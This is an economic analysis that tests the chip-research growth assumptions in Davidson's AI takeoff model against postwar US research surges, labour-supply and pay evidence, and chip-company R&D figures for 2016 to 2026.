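The 2025 update of the model moved wake-up much closer. Epoch AI had found that the effective computing power used to train leading AI systems, which combines hardware with better algorithms, was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. The update also assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Together, these changes brought the central forecast for full automation forward from about 2040 to 2028.

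In the central scenario, wake-up happens by the end of 2026, within a full range of 2025 to 2028, when AI can readily automate about 20 percent of AI research and 6 percent of the wider economy. The central date has now arrived, but it is hard to tell whether the forecast was right because nobody directly measures the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. Spending is easier to observe. By early 2025, companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of AI investment, mostly for AI chips. Wake-up, as the update defines it, would mean trillions of dollars spread across the whole supply chain.

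The update also raised the assumed growth of labour and capital in chip research before wake-up to the rate that Davidson had assumed only for afterwards. So in this version, wake-up no longer speeds up the human part of chip research.

The justification for this change was that AI hardware was becoming 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective each year. That is weak evidence of a surge in research spending. Under Davidson's central estimate of the returns to research, this pace requires cumulative spending to grow by only about 6 to 9 percent a year. He already put that growth at about 6 percent, so the lower end of the range requires no acceleration. The upper end would fit several years of 17 percent growth in annual spending.

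Davidson also described recognition as a matter of degree, although in the model it happens all at once. In 2023 he wrote that governments, investors and chipmakers already knew AI was strategically important but, judging by their actions, still greatly underestimated its potential. If their views change gradually, growth in chip research would probably rise over several years instead of jumping from 4 or 5 percent to 17 percent.

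## How fast research fields have expanded and what limits them

After 1950, several American government research programmes grew by about 15 percent a year or more for over a decade, so Davidson's central guess of 17 percent for chip research has precedents. But those programmes started small, and spending levelled off or fell soon after the surge. The supply of trained people would probably be the main limit on a similar surge in chip research. If spending grew faster than the trained workforce, some of the money would go into higher pay, and research would grow more slowly than spending.

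### The postwar surges

Three of Davidson's precedents can be checked against two historical tables in the US federal budget for 1999, *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* and *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*. The table below converts the spending to 2022 prices for comparison with Davidson's $80 billion base for chip research. The last column uses national totals from *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES).

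| Surge | Davidson's rate | Rate in budget tables | Spending at start | Spending at end | Share of US research at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence, 1950–1962 | 15% | 16% | $8 billion | $56 billion | 45% |
| Civilian, 1950–1966 | 17% | 18.5% | $3 billion | $58 billion | 35% |
| Space, 1954–1966 | 36% | 37% | $0.4 billion | $39 billion | 24% |

Davidson's growth rates are largely accurate, but his examples overlap. Space made up about two thirds of civilian research by 1966, and the rest grew by only about 12.5 percent a year.

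The growth rate for defence research is probably a little too high. Defence research more than doubles in the budget tables between 1958 and 1959, apparently because the government changed what it counted. Total federal research doubles in those tables that year, but rises by 46 percent in a second NCSES series, *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*, which records the money agencies committed instead of what they paid out. After inflation, federal research grew by about 15 percent a year between 1951 and 1962 in the NCSES series and by nearly 18 percent in the budget tables. A similar correction would lower the defence rate to about 14 percent.

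Davidson's fourth precedent is total federal research, which he estimates grew by 11 percent a year from 1937 to 1953. He calls the number "sketchy", and the budget table can't be used to check the whole period because it starts in 1949. It shows growth of 14.5 percent a year from 1949 to 1953. If 11 percent is right for the whole period, growth averaged about 10 percent a year over the first twelve years. The rate would have varied a lot in those years, which include the wartime mobilisation of tens of thousands of scientists and the demobilisation that followed.

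None of the three surges led to lasting growth. Defence research spending, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1964 and didn't pass that level again until 1984. Civilian research spending peaked in 1966 and was still slightly lower in the government's estimate for 1999. NASA's research spending fell by almost two thirds between 1966 and 1975. The Aerospace Industries Association's *National Technology Support* (1971) attributed the decline to the completion of development work for the Moon landings, tight budgets and changing national priorities. The association represented companies that had lost contracts, but its explanation fits the timing.

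A surge in chip research could last longer if each improvement in AI made the next one more valuable. Twelve years of growth at 17 percent would take spending from $80 billion to about $615 billion, or roughly 30 percent of what the world now spends on all research. Defence reached a larger share of American research spending, also in twelve years.

### Whether growth slows as a field gets bigger

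Even at the end of their surges, all three programmes were smaller than chip research is now. Civilian research had its largest yearly increase of the surge in 1964, when it grew by the equivalent of $13 billion. At 17 percent growth, chip research would grow by about $15 billion in the first year. Davidson's forecast therefore implies a larger yearly increase in dollars than any of these precedents.

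Relative to the size of the economy, however, chip research has at least as much room to grow as defence and civilian research had, because it takes only about 0.08 percent of world output. Defence research grew from 0.3 percent of American output in 1950 to 1.2 percent in 1962, and civilian research grew from 0.1 to 1.0 percent by 1966. The $13 billion increase in 1964 was about 9 percent of all American research that year, while $15 billion is less than 1 percent of the world's research today. These relative measures seem more useful than dollar amounts for judging how hard it would be to find people and equipment.

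Federal research did grow more slowly as it became larger. The Aerospace Industries Association, using National Science Foundation data, reports that it grew 13.9 percent a year in real terms from 1953 to 1961 and 6.8 percent from 1961 to 1966, then shrank 3 percent a year until 1971. But size can't be the whole explanation, because civilian research sped up as it grew. Its growth rate rose from about 9 percent a year between 1950 and 1958 to 28 percent between 1958 and 1966, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the United States decided to compete.

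Space research followed the same pattern more sharply. Research spending at the aeronautics agency that NASA replaced in 1958 grew by about 8 percent a year after inflation between 1954 and 1958. NASA's research spending nearly tripled in 1960 and then almost doubled every year until 1963. Growth fell to 22 percent in 1965 and 17 percent in 1966, and spending shrank in 1967. Growth may have slowed because a large programme is harder to expand, or only because NASA already had most of what it needed to reach the Moon.

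The NASA figures also weaken Davidson's case for an upper limit of about 35 percent a year. He argues partly that even space research, which started from a small base in the 1950s, didn't grow faster than that, yet it grew by about 53 percent a year from 1959 to 1966. But some of that growth came from NASA taking over existing military teams, and space was less than 1 percent of American research in 1959, while chip research is about 4 percent of the world's. Davidson's other reason, that doubling the whole chip research field in two years would be very hard, supports the limit better.

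Most fields grow far more slowly when nobody is trying to win a race. Research effort grew by 2 to 10 percent a year in the fields covered by *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Machine learning is a recent exception. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites estimates by the economist Tamay Besiroglu that imply research inputs grew by 20 percent a year in computer vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in work on graphs between 2012 and 2020. Davidson, the report's author, suspects that these rates are too high because they rely on counting people who publish papers. Machine learning was also easier to join than chip research, since a programmer could start with a computer and some data.

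### What the covid-19 surge shows about changing fields

The number of papers about covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Davidson took this as evidence that scientists are more able and willing to change fields than he had thought, but he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the existing experts.

Counts of covid-19 papers greatly exaggerate how much research effort rose. The disease was new in January 2020, so almost any activity would have produced an enormous percentage increase. A virologist who had studied other coronaviruses for years could enter the count without learning anything new, and an economist could enter it with one short paper. That paper would count as much as a large vaccine trial. Most of the authors were already working scientists, so their covid-19 papers took time away from other research.

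Federal funding rose much less. In the NCSES commitments series, federal research and development grew from $142 billion in 2019 to $190 billion in 2021, or about 11 percent a year after inflation, helped by emergency covid-19 funding. Development accounted for 90 percent of the increase, while basic and applied research barely kept up with inflation. The $47 billion rise may overstate the extra work done by 2021. The companies, universities and laboratories that did the research reported only $12 billion more federal funding over the same two years, perhaps because some of the money reached them later or paid for things they didn't count as research.

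Covid-19 is still useful evidence that talented people will change subjects quickly when the need is obvious. If chip companies recruited outsiders, some could contribute fairly soon, such as physicists who already work on thin films. Others would need years of practice with tools that only a few companies have.

### How long it takes to train more researchers

An undergraduate degree takes about four years, and Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, puts a doctorate at another four to eight. A student who starts university in the first year of a surge might join a chip laboratory four years later with a bachelor's degree, or eight to twelve years later with a doctorate. Davidson's overall median estimate is that AI will go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in only about three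 years.

Romer assumed that hiring and equipping a research worker cost about $200,000 a year, or about $320,000 in 2022 prices. At that cost, $80 billion pays for roughly 250,000 people, and growth of 17 percent would require about 46,000 more in the first year. The real numbers are probably higher, since much chip research is done in countries where engineers earn less.

The industry was already worried about finding enough people for much slower growth. In 2023 SIA projected that the American chip workforce, including factory staff, would grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, or about 4 percent a year. It expected about 67,000 of the new jobs to go unfilled if American students kept completing degrees at the same rate. SIA was lobbying for public money for training, so it had an interest in finding a shortage. Even if it overstated the shortage, growth of 17 percent a year would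 be four times as fast as the growth it projected.

Universities can expand, though they have been slow to do it. American doctorates in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in the mid-1980s to 19,000 in 1995, or nearly 5 percent a year. Foreign students accounted for most of the increase. The number of undergraduate engineering degrees was the same in 1995 as in 1981. Romer suggests that universities with fixed numbers of staff respond to extra demand for science by making courses harder to pass. In a sample of 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English.

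Immigration expands research in one country much more than it does worldwide. The United States could attract chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, but worldwide chip research wouldn't grow if they did the same work in a different place.

The postwar surges lasted long enough for the supply of researchers to catch up. Scientists and engineers doing research rose from 0.3 percent of the American labour force in 1950 to 0.8 percent in the late 1960s. That share grew by about 5.5 percent a year, and the number of researchers grew faster because the labour force was also growing. Government policy also added to supply directly. Romer gives the example of computer science, which the government helped establish as an academic subject in the 1960s. Supply can also overshoot, because students choose a subject when pay is high and graduate after demand has fallen. Engineering has gone through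 several such cycles.

### How much of the money becomes higher pay

Romer starts with a simple identity. If people were the only input, research spending would equal the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay:

*E* = *N* × *w*

When the number of researchers *N* can't change, any increase in spending *E* goes entirely into pay, *w*. If the number does respond, the result depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. In continuous rates:

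*growth in researchers = growth in spending × ε / (1 + ε)*

With an elasticity of 1, half of any growth in spending would go into pay. With an elasticity of 3, a quarter would.

The best-known evidence comes from Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared the pay of American scientists and engineers in a national household survey with changes in federal research spending. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose with federal spending for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work had a lot to do with defence, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers. This difference makes it less likely that a general boom in engineering pay explains the result.

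Federal research spending as a share of the economy rose by 11 percent between 1980 and 1984. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised pay in the most exposed professions, by 6.2 percent for physicists and 5 percent for aeronautical engineers. Higher pay makes research more expensive for companies that get no government money, so they do less of it.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, roughly a quarter to a third of the extra money goes to higher pay. Forbes ASAP reported that most of it went into salaries, which is hard to reconcile with Goolsbee's own range.

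Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* compared research spending and research employment in a group of rich countries and found that subsidies raised both, but that the effect on spending was 20 to 30 percent larger. On those figures, about a fifth of the extra spending went to higher pay. Thomson and Jensen (2013), in *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment*, used data from 25 countries and found that research employment responded to tax incentives slightly more strongly than earlier studies had found for spending. This suggests little or no effect on pay, although comparing their employment estimate with other studies' spending estimates is a weaker test than measuring both in the same data.

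A much more pessimistic estimate comes from American patents. Between 1970 and 2019, when the market value of patents in a field rose by 1 percent, the number of inventors applying for patents in it rose by only 0.14 percent. In the later part of that period, the number rose by only 0.07 percent. The table applies each result to research spending that grows by 17 percent a year.

| Evidence | Share of extra spending absorbed by pay | Growth in research effort |
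|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Jensen | little or none | about 17% |
| *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* | 17–23% | 13–14% |
| Goolsbee | 23–33% | 11–13% |
| Patent values, 1970–2019 | 88% | 2% |

The last row is probably too low for a chip surge, because patent values are only a stand-in for what inventors earn. An engineer may not know or care that patents in another field have become more valuable, but would find it harder to ignore a job offer at twice the salary. The middle rows come from more direct evidence, but they describe fairly small changes in funding. A surge of 17 percent a year would use up the people who could switch easily, so higher pay would probably absorb more than a third of the added spending in the first few years and less once new graduates arrived.

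Competition between chip companies could make the problem worse. *Inelastic Supply of Innovators, Monopsony Power, and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2024) models established companies that hire researchers partly to keep them away from new rivals, and that do this more when researchers are scarce. A surge in spending could therefore fund a lot of hiring that adds little to research.

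Davidson's estimate of the returns to research could also be too high for a surge in spending, because of rising pay. The estimate comes from decades in which spending grew by 4 to 10 percent a year, when competition for researchers would have been less intense.

### Fabrication lines and development cycles

Testing a new idea for a transistor requires making the device and measuring it. Gottscho, Levine and colleagues (2022) explain why this is difficult in *Innovating at Speed and at Scale*. Contract manufacturers usually run their factories at full capacity to stay profitable, which leaves no time for other people's experiments. They are also reluctant to change the thickness of a film or the concentration of an added element, because their equipment runs best within a narrow range. They are even more reluctant to use new materials, which could contaminate the tools.

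An AI boom would further limit experiments on production lines. Higher demand would give chip companies more money for research, but it would also raise wafer prices, so each day of experiments would cost the manufacturer more in lost sales.

Separate research lines would help, but they take time to build and need many of the same machines as factories. Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a full chip factory. Gottscho and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, a national network of laboratories that test ideas on small pieces of wafer before moving to full-sized ones. However, a process that works on a small piece may fail on a whole wafer, and nobody has a reliable way of scaling up the result. Gottscho worked for Lam Research, which sells chipmaking equipment, and some of his coauthors were at universities that would benefit from such a network. Despite these interests,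 the obstacles they describe are plausible, particularly for researchers outside the big manufacturers.

Davidson found that munitions output mostly grew by 20 to 45 percent a year during the Second World War, which suggests how fast the supply of equipment can grow under pressure. But much of that growth came from converting existing factories, and no other kind of factory can be converted to make advanced chips.

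Some delays arise because research steps have to happen in order. Engineers can't choose the next experiment until they have measured the last one, and the most accurate images of a new device come from electron microscopes that are slow and expensive to use. A design team needs a reasonably stable manufacturing process before it can finish a chip for it. More money can pay for several approaches at once, as TSMC already does when overlapping teams develop successive processes, but it does much less to shorten any one of them. A surge in spending that began today might affect chip designs within a couple of years and manufacturing processes much later.

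### AI systems as researchers

AI systems, which Davidson's 17 percent leaves out, could matter more than any of the precedents because they avoid the shortage of people. Once a developer has trained a system that can do a chip engineer's task, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows. In 2023 Davidson estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, but even a cost ten times higher, $100 an hour, would be less than the $160 an hour implied by Romer's cost of a research worker.

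Chip design looks like the easiest part to hand over to AI. Davidson expects AI to do relatively well at tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and engineers already have software that tests whether a circuit does what it should. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a circuit for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, and that Google had adopted the change for a forthcoming AI chip. This small improvement to one circuit, which engineers had already optimised heavily, is good evidence that AI can contribute to real designs, but we can infer very little from it about what share of the design work AI does.

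If AI did half of chip designers' work at negligible cost, it would free roughly 17 percent of the industry's research budget, about as much as one year of growth at Davidson's rate. This estimate assumes that labour makes up the same share of costs in design as it does in research at US chip manufacturers, about two thirds. Design takes about 53 percent of the industry's research money, so designers' pay would be about 35 percent of the total. The gain would be larger if cheap AI labour let companies explore far more designs than they could afford to pay people to try.

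Companies may get little of this benefit until AI can do most of a job. Davidson points out that automating one step can require people to prepare its inputs in a special format, which uses up some of the time saved. Chip design involves many linked steps and tools, so an AI system good at one might speed up the whole project only slightly.

Manufacturing research would be harder to speed up. Gottscho and colleagues want detailed simulations of production lines, which could predict whether a new step will work before anyone makes a wafer. AI could run and improve such simulations, but individual companies hold most of the data they need, and researchers would still have to test the predictions on real wafers. In Davidson's model of the whole economy, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same. If chip research works similarly,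 AI could end the shortage of engineers, but a shortage of machines could still delay research.

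## What the AI chip boom has done to research spending

Research spending at eleven of the largest chip and equipment companies grew by about 7 percent a year after inflation from 2021 to 2025, roughly the same rate as in the previous five years. Spending rose extremely fast at a few AI chip designers, above all Nvidia. Growth slowed at most of the other companies, and Intel cut its budget. Early figures for 2026 point to much faster growth, though most of it comes from Nvidia and Samsung.

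The boom is a partial test of Davidson's question, because AI chips became far more valuable within a few years, when the industry already had a large research base. But the incentive is still much weaker than the one he expects in a takeoff.

### Eleven companies from 2016 to 2025

The table shows approximate research spending from the companies' accounts, in billions of dollars at each year's average exchange rate. For several companies, the 2025 figure is sales multiplied by the share of sales spent on research, taken from *삼성전자, 작년 R&D·설비투자 90조…반도체 기업 1위* (권, 2026), a Korean news report on data from the research firm CEO Score. The growth rates are continuously compounded and adjusted for US consumer price inflation, which averaged 2.4 percent a year in the first period and 4.3 percent in the second. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its 2025 figure covers the year to January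 2026.

| Company | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 | Real growth per year, 2016–2021 | Real growth per year, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.5 | 5.3 | 18.5 | 23% | 27% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 18% | 22% |
| Broadcom | 2.7 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 9% | 16% |
| TSMC | 2.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 12% | 10% |
| ASML | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 16% | 10% |
| Applied Materials | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7% | 5% |
| Micron | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 8% | 5% |
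| Samsung (whole company) | 12.8 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 6% | 3% |
| SK hynix | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% | 2% |
| Qualcomm | 5.2 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 4% | 1% |
| Intel | 12.7 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 1% | −7% |
| **Total** | **44.2** | **71.4** | **112.1** | **7%** | **7%** |

Nvidia accounts for almost a third of the $41 billion increase in research spending since 2021, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom together account for 60 percent. Excluding Nvidia, research spending grew by about 6 percent a year in the first period and 4 percent in the second.

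Research spending in Asia and Europe grew faster than the dollar figures suggest, because exchange rates changed. The South Korean won lost about a fifth of its value against the dollar between 2021 and 2025, so Samsung's research budget grew by 13 percent a year in won, before adjusting for inflation, but only 7 percent in dollars. SK hynix's grew by about 12 percent a year in won. With exchange rates held at their 2021 levels, real growth for the whole group rises from 7 percent a year in the first period to 9 percent in the second. These constant-rate figures are probably the better measure of how much research the companies did, because they pay most of their engineers in local currency.

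So growth either did not accelerate or accelerated modestly. This result also depends on using 2021 as the dividing year, because research spending had already jumped that year, before the AI boom. It rose by 13 percent across the industry and by 18 percent at the ten biggest spenders, according to IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022). Growth would look faster if the second period started in 2020, but some of the increase would then come from the pandemic rebound rather than AI.

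### Davidson's examples brought up to date

The next table compares Davidson's growth rates for three companies with their accounts, in each company's own currency and before inflation.

| Company | Davidson, 2016–2021 | Accounts, 2016–2021 | Accounts, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Nvidia | 19% | 26% | 31% |
| TSMC | 4–5% | 11% | 17% |

His ASML figure matches the accounts only before adjusting for inflation, so the company rates aren't directly comparable with his real growth rates for the industry. Nvidia's rate depends on how its financial years are matched to calendar years. Moving the start and end years back by one gives about 22 percent, closer to his number. Nvidia's recent growth is 36.9 percent a year according to opencapital.sh, the compound equivalent of 31 percent.

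TSMC's research spending grew much faster than he thought, and its growth then sped up, reaching 21 percent in 2025. This is the most important correction, because slow growth at TSMC would have been a reason to expect a weak response to AI.

ASML's research spending slowed slightly even though it is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Sales of chipmaking equipment were growing more slowly than sales of AI chips. Worldwide equipment sales rose 15 percent in 2025, to $135.1 billion (SEMI 2026).

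### What the company totals include besides chip research

Samsung reports research spending for the whole company, which also makes phones, televisions and household appliances. IC Insights counted $5.6 billion of it as semiconductor research in 2020, according to TechPowerUp. That was less than a third of Samsung's research spending that year, so its 2025 total of $26.5 billion probably includes far more research on other products than on chips. Research spending at the other ten companies has grown between 8 and 9 percent a year since 2021, faster than with Samsung included.

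Nvidia's research includes a lot of software. The products NVIDIA (2026) announced in a single quarter include AI models for robots and self-driving cars, programming tools, and systems for running data centres. Some of this software makes Nvidia's chips more useful without improving the chips themselves. Nvidia also rents computing for its researchers, and in January 2026 it had $27 billion of multi-year cloud agreements to support research and development, according to NVIDIA. Spread over five or six years, that would be about $5 billion a year, or a quarter of its research budget. Much of the growth in Nvidia's research budget could therefore be spending on computers, which is easier to expand quickly than a staff of chip engineers.

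Pay in company shares distorts the growth in Nvidia's research spending less than it seems to. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* lists $6.4 billion of share pay for the whole company in the year to January 2026, up 80 percent in two years, while research spending rose 113 percent. Even if all of the share pay had gone to researchers, excluding it would make research growth look faster.

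Profit-sharing may have had a larger effect at TSMC. At the end of 2025 the company owed employees and directors NT$103 billion in bonuses and compensation linked to profit, 46 percent more than a year earlier. The part that goes to research staff counts as research spending, so that spending rises with profit even if the same people do the same work.

Acquisitions can also add research that another company was already doing. AMD bought the chip designer Xilinx in 2022, and Broadcom bought VMware, a software company, in 2023. Broadcom's research budget rose by more than three quarters in its next financial year. If the two deals account for about $5 billion of the 2025 total, they raised growth for the eleven companies by about one percentage point a year. Without the acquisitions, Broadcom's growth would have been about 5 percent instead of 16 percent, while AMD's would still have been close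 to 20 percent.

Nvidia's acquisitions add little to its reported research spending. It paid $13 billion in cash for the chip company Groq, but the price of an acquisition goes on the balance sheet, and only related costs, such as special payments to staff, count as research spending. In the six months to July 2026, those costs made up $337 million of Nvidia's $13.4 billion in research spending.

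The group of eleven also misses some of the boom because it leaves out start-ups, Chinese companies, and AI developers that design their own chips, such as Google. Chinese companies did only 3.1 percent of the industry's research in 2021, according to I-Connect007's *Americas' Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending*, but their share may have grown since the United States restricted chip exports to China.

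### An estimate for the whole industry

IC Insights' 2022 bulletin gives a starting point for estimating the industry's total research spending. It lists $71.4 billion for 2021 and forecasts $80.5 billion for 2022, but these figures probably belong to 2020 and 2021. If so, 9 percent growth in 2022 would bring the total to $87.7 billion, and growth of 5.5 percent a year after that would bring it to $108.6 billion in 2026, which matches the bulletin's forecast.

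Eight of the companies in the table, excluding Samsung and the two equipment makers, spent about $46 billion of the industry's $80.5 billion in research spending in 2021, and $77 billion in 2025. The rest of the industry, including Samsung's chip business, spent about $34 billion in 2021. If that spending stayed level in unadjusted dollars, the industry total reached $111 billion in 2025. If it grew by 10 percent a year, the total was about $128 billion.

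On these assumptions, real research spending grew by 4 to 7 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with a little under 5 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. The estimate still includes VMware and Nvidia's software, so the true rate for chip research is probably in the lower part of the range.

The industry spent more on research than IC Insights forecast before the boom. That forecast implied about $103 billion for 2025, and the actual total was probably 8 to 25 percent higher. Some of the difference is inflation.

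### How research compares with sales

Without adjusting for inflation, world chip sales grew by 9 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and research spending grew by 8 to 12 percent a year. At about $120 billion, research spending in 2025 was 15 percent of sales, almost the same share as in 2021. The usual link between research spending and sales therefore seems to have held for the industry as a whole.

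This stable average covers very different companies. Research took 26.1 percent of sales at Intel in 2025 and 23.4 percent at AMD, but 8.6 percent at Nvidia and 6.7 percent at SK hynix, as 권 reports. Intel was cutting research but still had the highest share because its sales were weak. Nvidia was expanding research faster than any other company in the table, but its share fell from 14.2 percent to 8.6 percent in two years because its sales grew even faster.

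Research spending also responded fairly similarly to sales at Nvidia and TSMC. Between the financial years ending in January 2024 and January 2026, Nvidia's sales rose 3.5-fold and its research spending rose 2.1-fold. In continuously compounded terms, research spending grew about 60 percent as fast as sales. The ratio was about 70 percent at TSMC in 2025, when sales rose by 32 percent, and at Nvidia in the first half of its current financial year, when research spending grew by 62 percent and sales by 96 percent.

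This gap could be temporary. Hiring engineers and starting projects takes time, so research spending might catch up if sales levelled off. It could also be permanent, since a company doesn't need twice as many designers to sell twice as many copies of a chip. The boom is too recent to tell which is the case.

TSMC's latest figures show no sign yet of research spending catching up with sales. Its total operating expenses, most of which are for research, fell from 8.4 percent of sales in the last quarter of 2025 to 7.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Statementdog's transcripts of its results calls (*台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* and *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). In dollars, expenses rose by about 11 percent over that period while sales rose by 19 percent.

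### What happens when sales double in a year

The industry's sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025, according to LaRocca, slightly more than the $791.7 billion first reported. Forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. SIA expects $1.5 trillion (TechNews, *全球半導體今年銷售估 1.5 兆美元創新高，AI 部署驅動*, 2026), and *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T* (Tsai, 2026) forecasts $1.6 trillion.

Research spending can't grow that fast. It would have to rise from about $120 billion to nearly $230 billion in 2026 to stay at 15 percent of sales, and the increase would exceed the industry's entire research spending in 2021. If research spending grew by 20 percent, its share of sales would fall to about 9.5 percent, probably the lowest since the 1980s. Even if it grew by 40 percent, which would be extraordinary for the whole industry, the share would fall to 11 percent.

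A fall of this kind would be weak evidence that companies value research less, because so much of the rise in sales comes from memory. According to Parallel's *Semiconductor Market Research Report*, WSTS raised its 2026 sales forecast from $975 billion to $1.51 trillion between December and May. The report attributes the change in forecasts to rising memory prices and AI demand. Tsai also describes memory as the main source of growth.

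In 2025, memory still contributed less to the growth in chip sales than logic chips, which include AI processors. Logic sales rose 39.9 percent to $301.9 billion, while memory sales rose 34.8 percent to $223.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Logic therefore contributed about 53 percent of the year's growth and memory about 36 percent.

Memory's contribution to the growth forecast for 2026 depends on how fast sales of other chips rise. Those sales were about $569 billion in 2025. If they rise by 40 percent in 2026, as logic sales did in 2025, they will reach about $800 billion. For the industry to meet the forecast, memory would have to bring in the other $710 billion, more than three times its 2025 sales, and would account for about two thirds of the industry's growth. If sales of other chips rise by 60 percent, memory would still account for about half. Most of memory's growth must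 come from higher prices, since memory makers can't triple production in a year.

Memory companies have good reason not to base research budgets on prices like these. Many past booms have ended in a glut, and companies can't hire and dismiss engineers as quickly as prices change. During the last slump, Samsung's operating profit fell from 51.6 trillion won in 2021 to 6.6 trillion in 2023, according to 권, while its combined spending on research and capital rose from 72.2 trillion to 88.9 trillion. Since Samsung didn't cut its spending then, we probably shouldn't expect it to double its research budget when profits soar.

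If memory sales stayed at their 2025 level and other sales rose by 40 percent, total sales would be about $1 trillion. Research spending would have to grow by about 27 percent to remain at 15 percent of sales. That growth rate is a more reasonable standard for judging research spending in 2026 than a doubling.

### Early figures for 2026

Nvidia's research spending is on course to reach about $30 billion in the year to January 2027, up from $18.5 billion the year before. The company spent $13.4 billion on research in the first half. Its total operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the third quarter, and it expects about $11 billion in the fourth, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $30 billion estimate assumes that research remains about 83 percent of operating expenses. The fourth quarter has an extra week, which adds a little to the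 annual total.

Farooqui (2026) reports in *Samsung's 2026 R&D spend tops $19 billion with room to grow* that Samsung spent more than $19 billion on research from January to June 2026, already over 70 percent of what it spent in all of 2025. At the same pace, Samsung would spend about $38 billion over the full year, though the total again covers the whole company and may include larger bonuses. 권 notes that Korean chip workers have been demanding a bigger share of the industry's profits.

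If the other nine companies keep growing at their average rate since 2021, the eleven will spend about $142 billion in 2026, roughly 27 percent more than in 2025. Nvidia and Samsung would account for nearly four fifths of the increase. Even after inflation, the 27 percent growth would be well above Davidson's 17 percent, but it would take several such years to show that a field this large can sustain his rate.

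### Where the rest of the money went

The companies with the most to gain from AI could have spent much more on research than they did. Nvidia's operating profit in the year to January 2026 was $130 billion, seven times its research budget. Nvidia reports that it returned $41.1 billion to shareholders that year, which is more than twice what it spent on research. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned another $28.1 billion, about three times its total operating expenses.

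A lack of money therefore didn't limit Nvidia's research. The company also captures an unusually large share of the value of its chips, since it keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs. The loss of research benefits to customers is therefore a weaker explanation for limited research at Nvidia than at most chip companies.

A shortage of suitable engineers, or limits on how quickly managers can absorb new teams, would explain the pattern better. Another possibility is that Nvidia doesn't need a much bigger lead over its rivals. When customers want more chips than the company can deliver, it may gain more from securing production than from making the next chip slightly better.

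To secure production, Nvidia increased its supply-related commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, from $95 billion in January 2026 to $390 billion in October. It also announced partnerships with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements. Neither sum pays directly for chip research.

Companies that own factories also spent more on them than on research. Based on 권's figures, Samsung, TSMC, Intel, SK hynix, Nvidia and Micron together invested about $209 billion in 2025, including about $75 billion in research. TSMC's capital spending rose by 33 percent that year, while its research spending rose by 21 percent. According to *TSMC Tops $100B Revenue with 36% Growth, Margins Hit 62.3% in Q4*, the company planned capital spending of $52 to $56 billion in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025.

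This is roughly what a company would do if it expected strong demand over the next few years. A new factory earns money as soon as it makes chips that customers already want, while process research takes much longer to pay off.

### Public money

Governments have mostly paid for factories too. TSMC received NT$76 billion (about $2.4 billion) in government grants for property, plant and equipment in 2025. Its accounts list no other government grants that year.

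The research part of the American CHIPS Act is also small compared with company budgets. If the government spent all $11 billion evenly over five years, it would add $2.2 billion a year. Nvidia increased its research spending by more than twice that amount in the first half of 2026 alone. Public programmes can't explain much of the recent growth in spending, but they can matter more than their size suggests if they pay for basic research or shared laboratories that companies would not fund.

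Taiwan shows how much one company can affect a country's research spending. Taiwan's spending across all fields rose 8.5 percent in 2025 to NT$1.13 trillion (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan’s R&D investment reaches NT$1.13 trillion in 2025*). TSMC's research spending rose by NT$42 billion, equal to nearly half of the national increase, although the company does some of its research abroad. Without TSMC, the total would have grown by about 5.5 percent.

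### Wake-up or an ordinary upswing

Research spending at Nvidia and AMD grew by 10 percent or more a year between 2021 and 2025, but it had already been growing faster than 10 percent a year before then. Growth was about 10 percent a year at TSMC and ASML. Broadcom exceeded 10 percent only because it acquired VMware. Samsung and SK hynix came close to 10 percent when measured in won, but Intel, Qualcomm, Micron and Applied Materials were well below it. Growth for the industry as a whole was below 10 percent by every estimate here.

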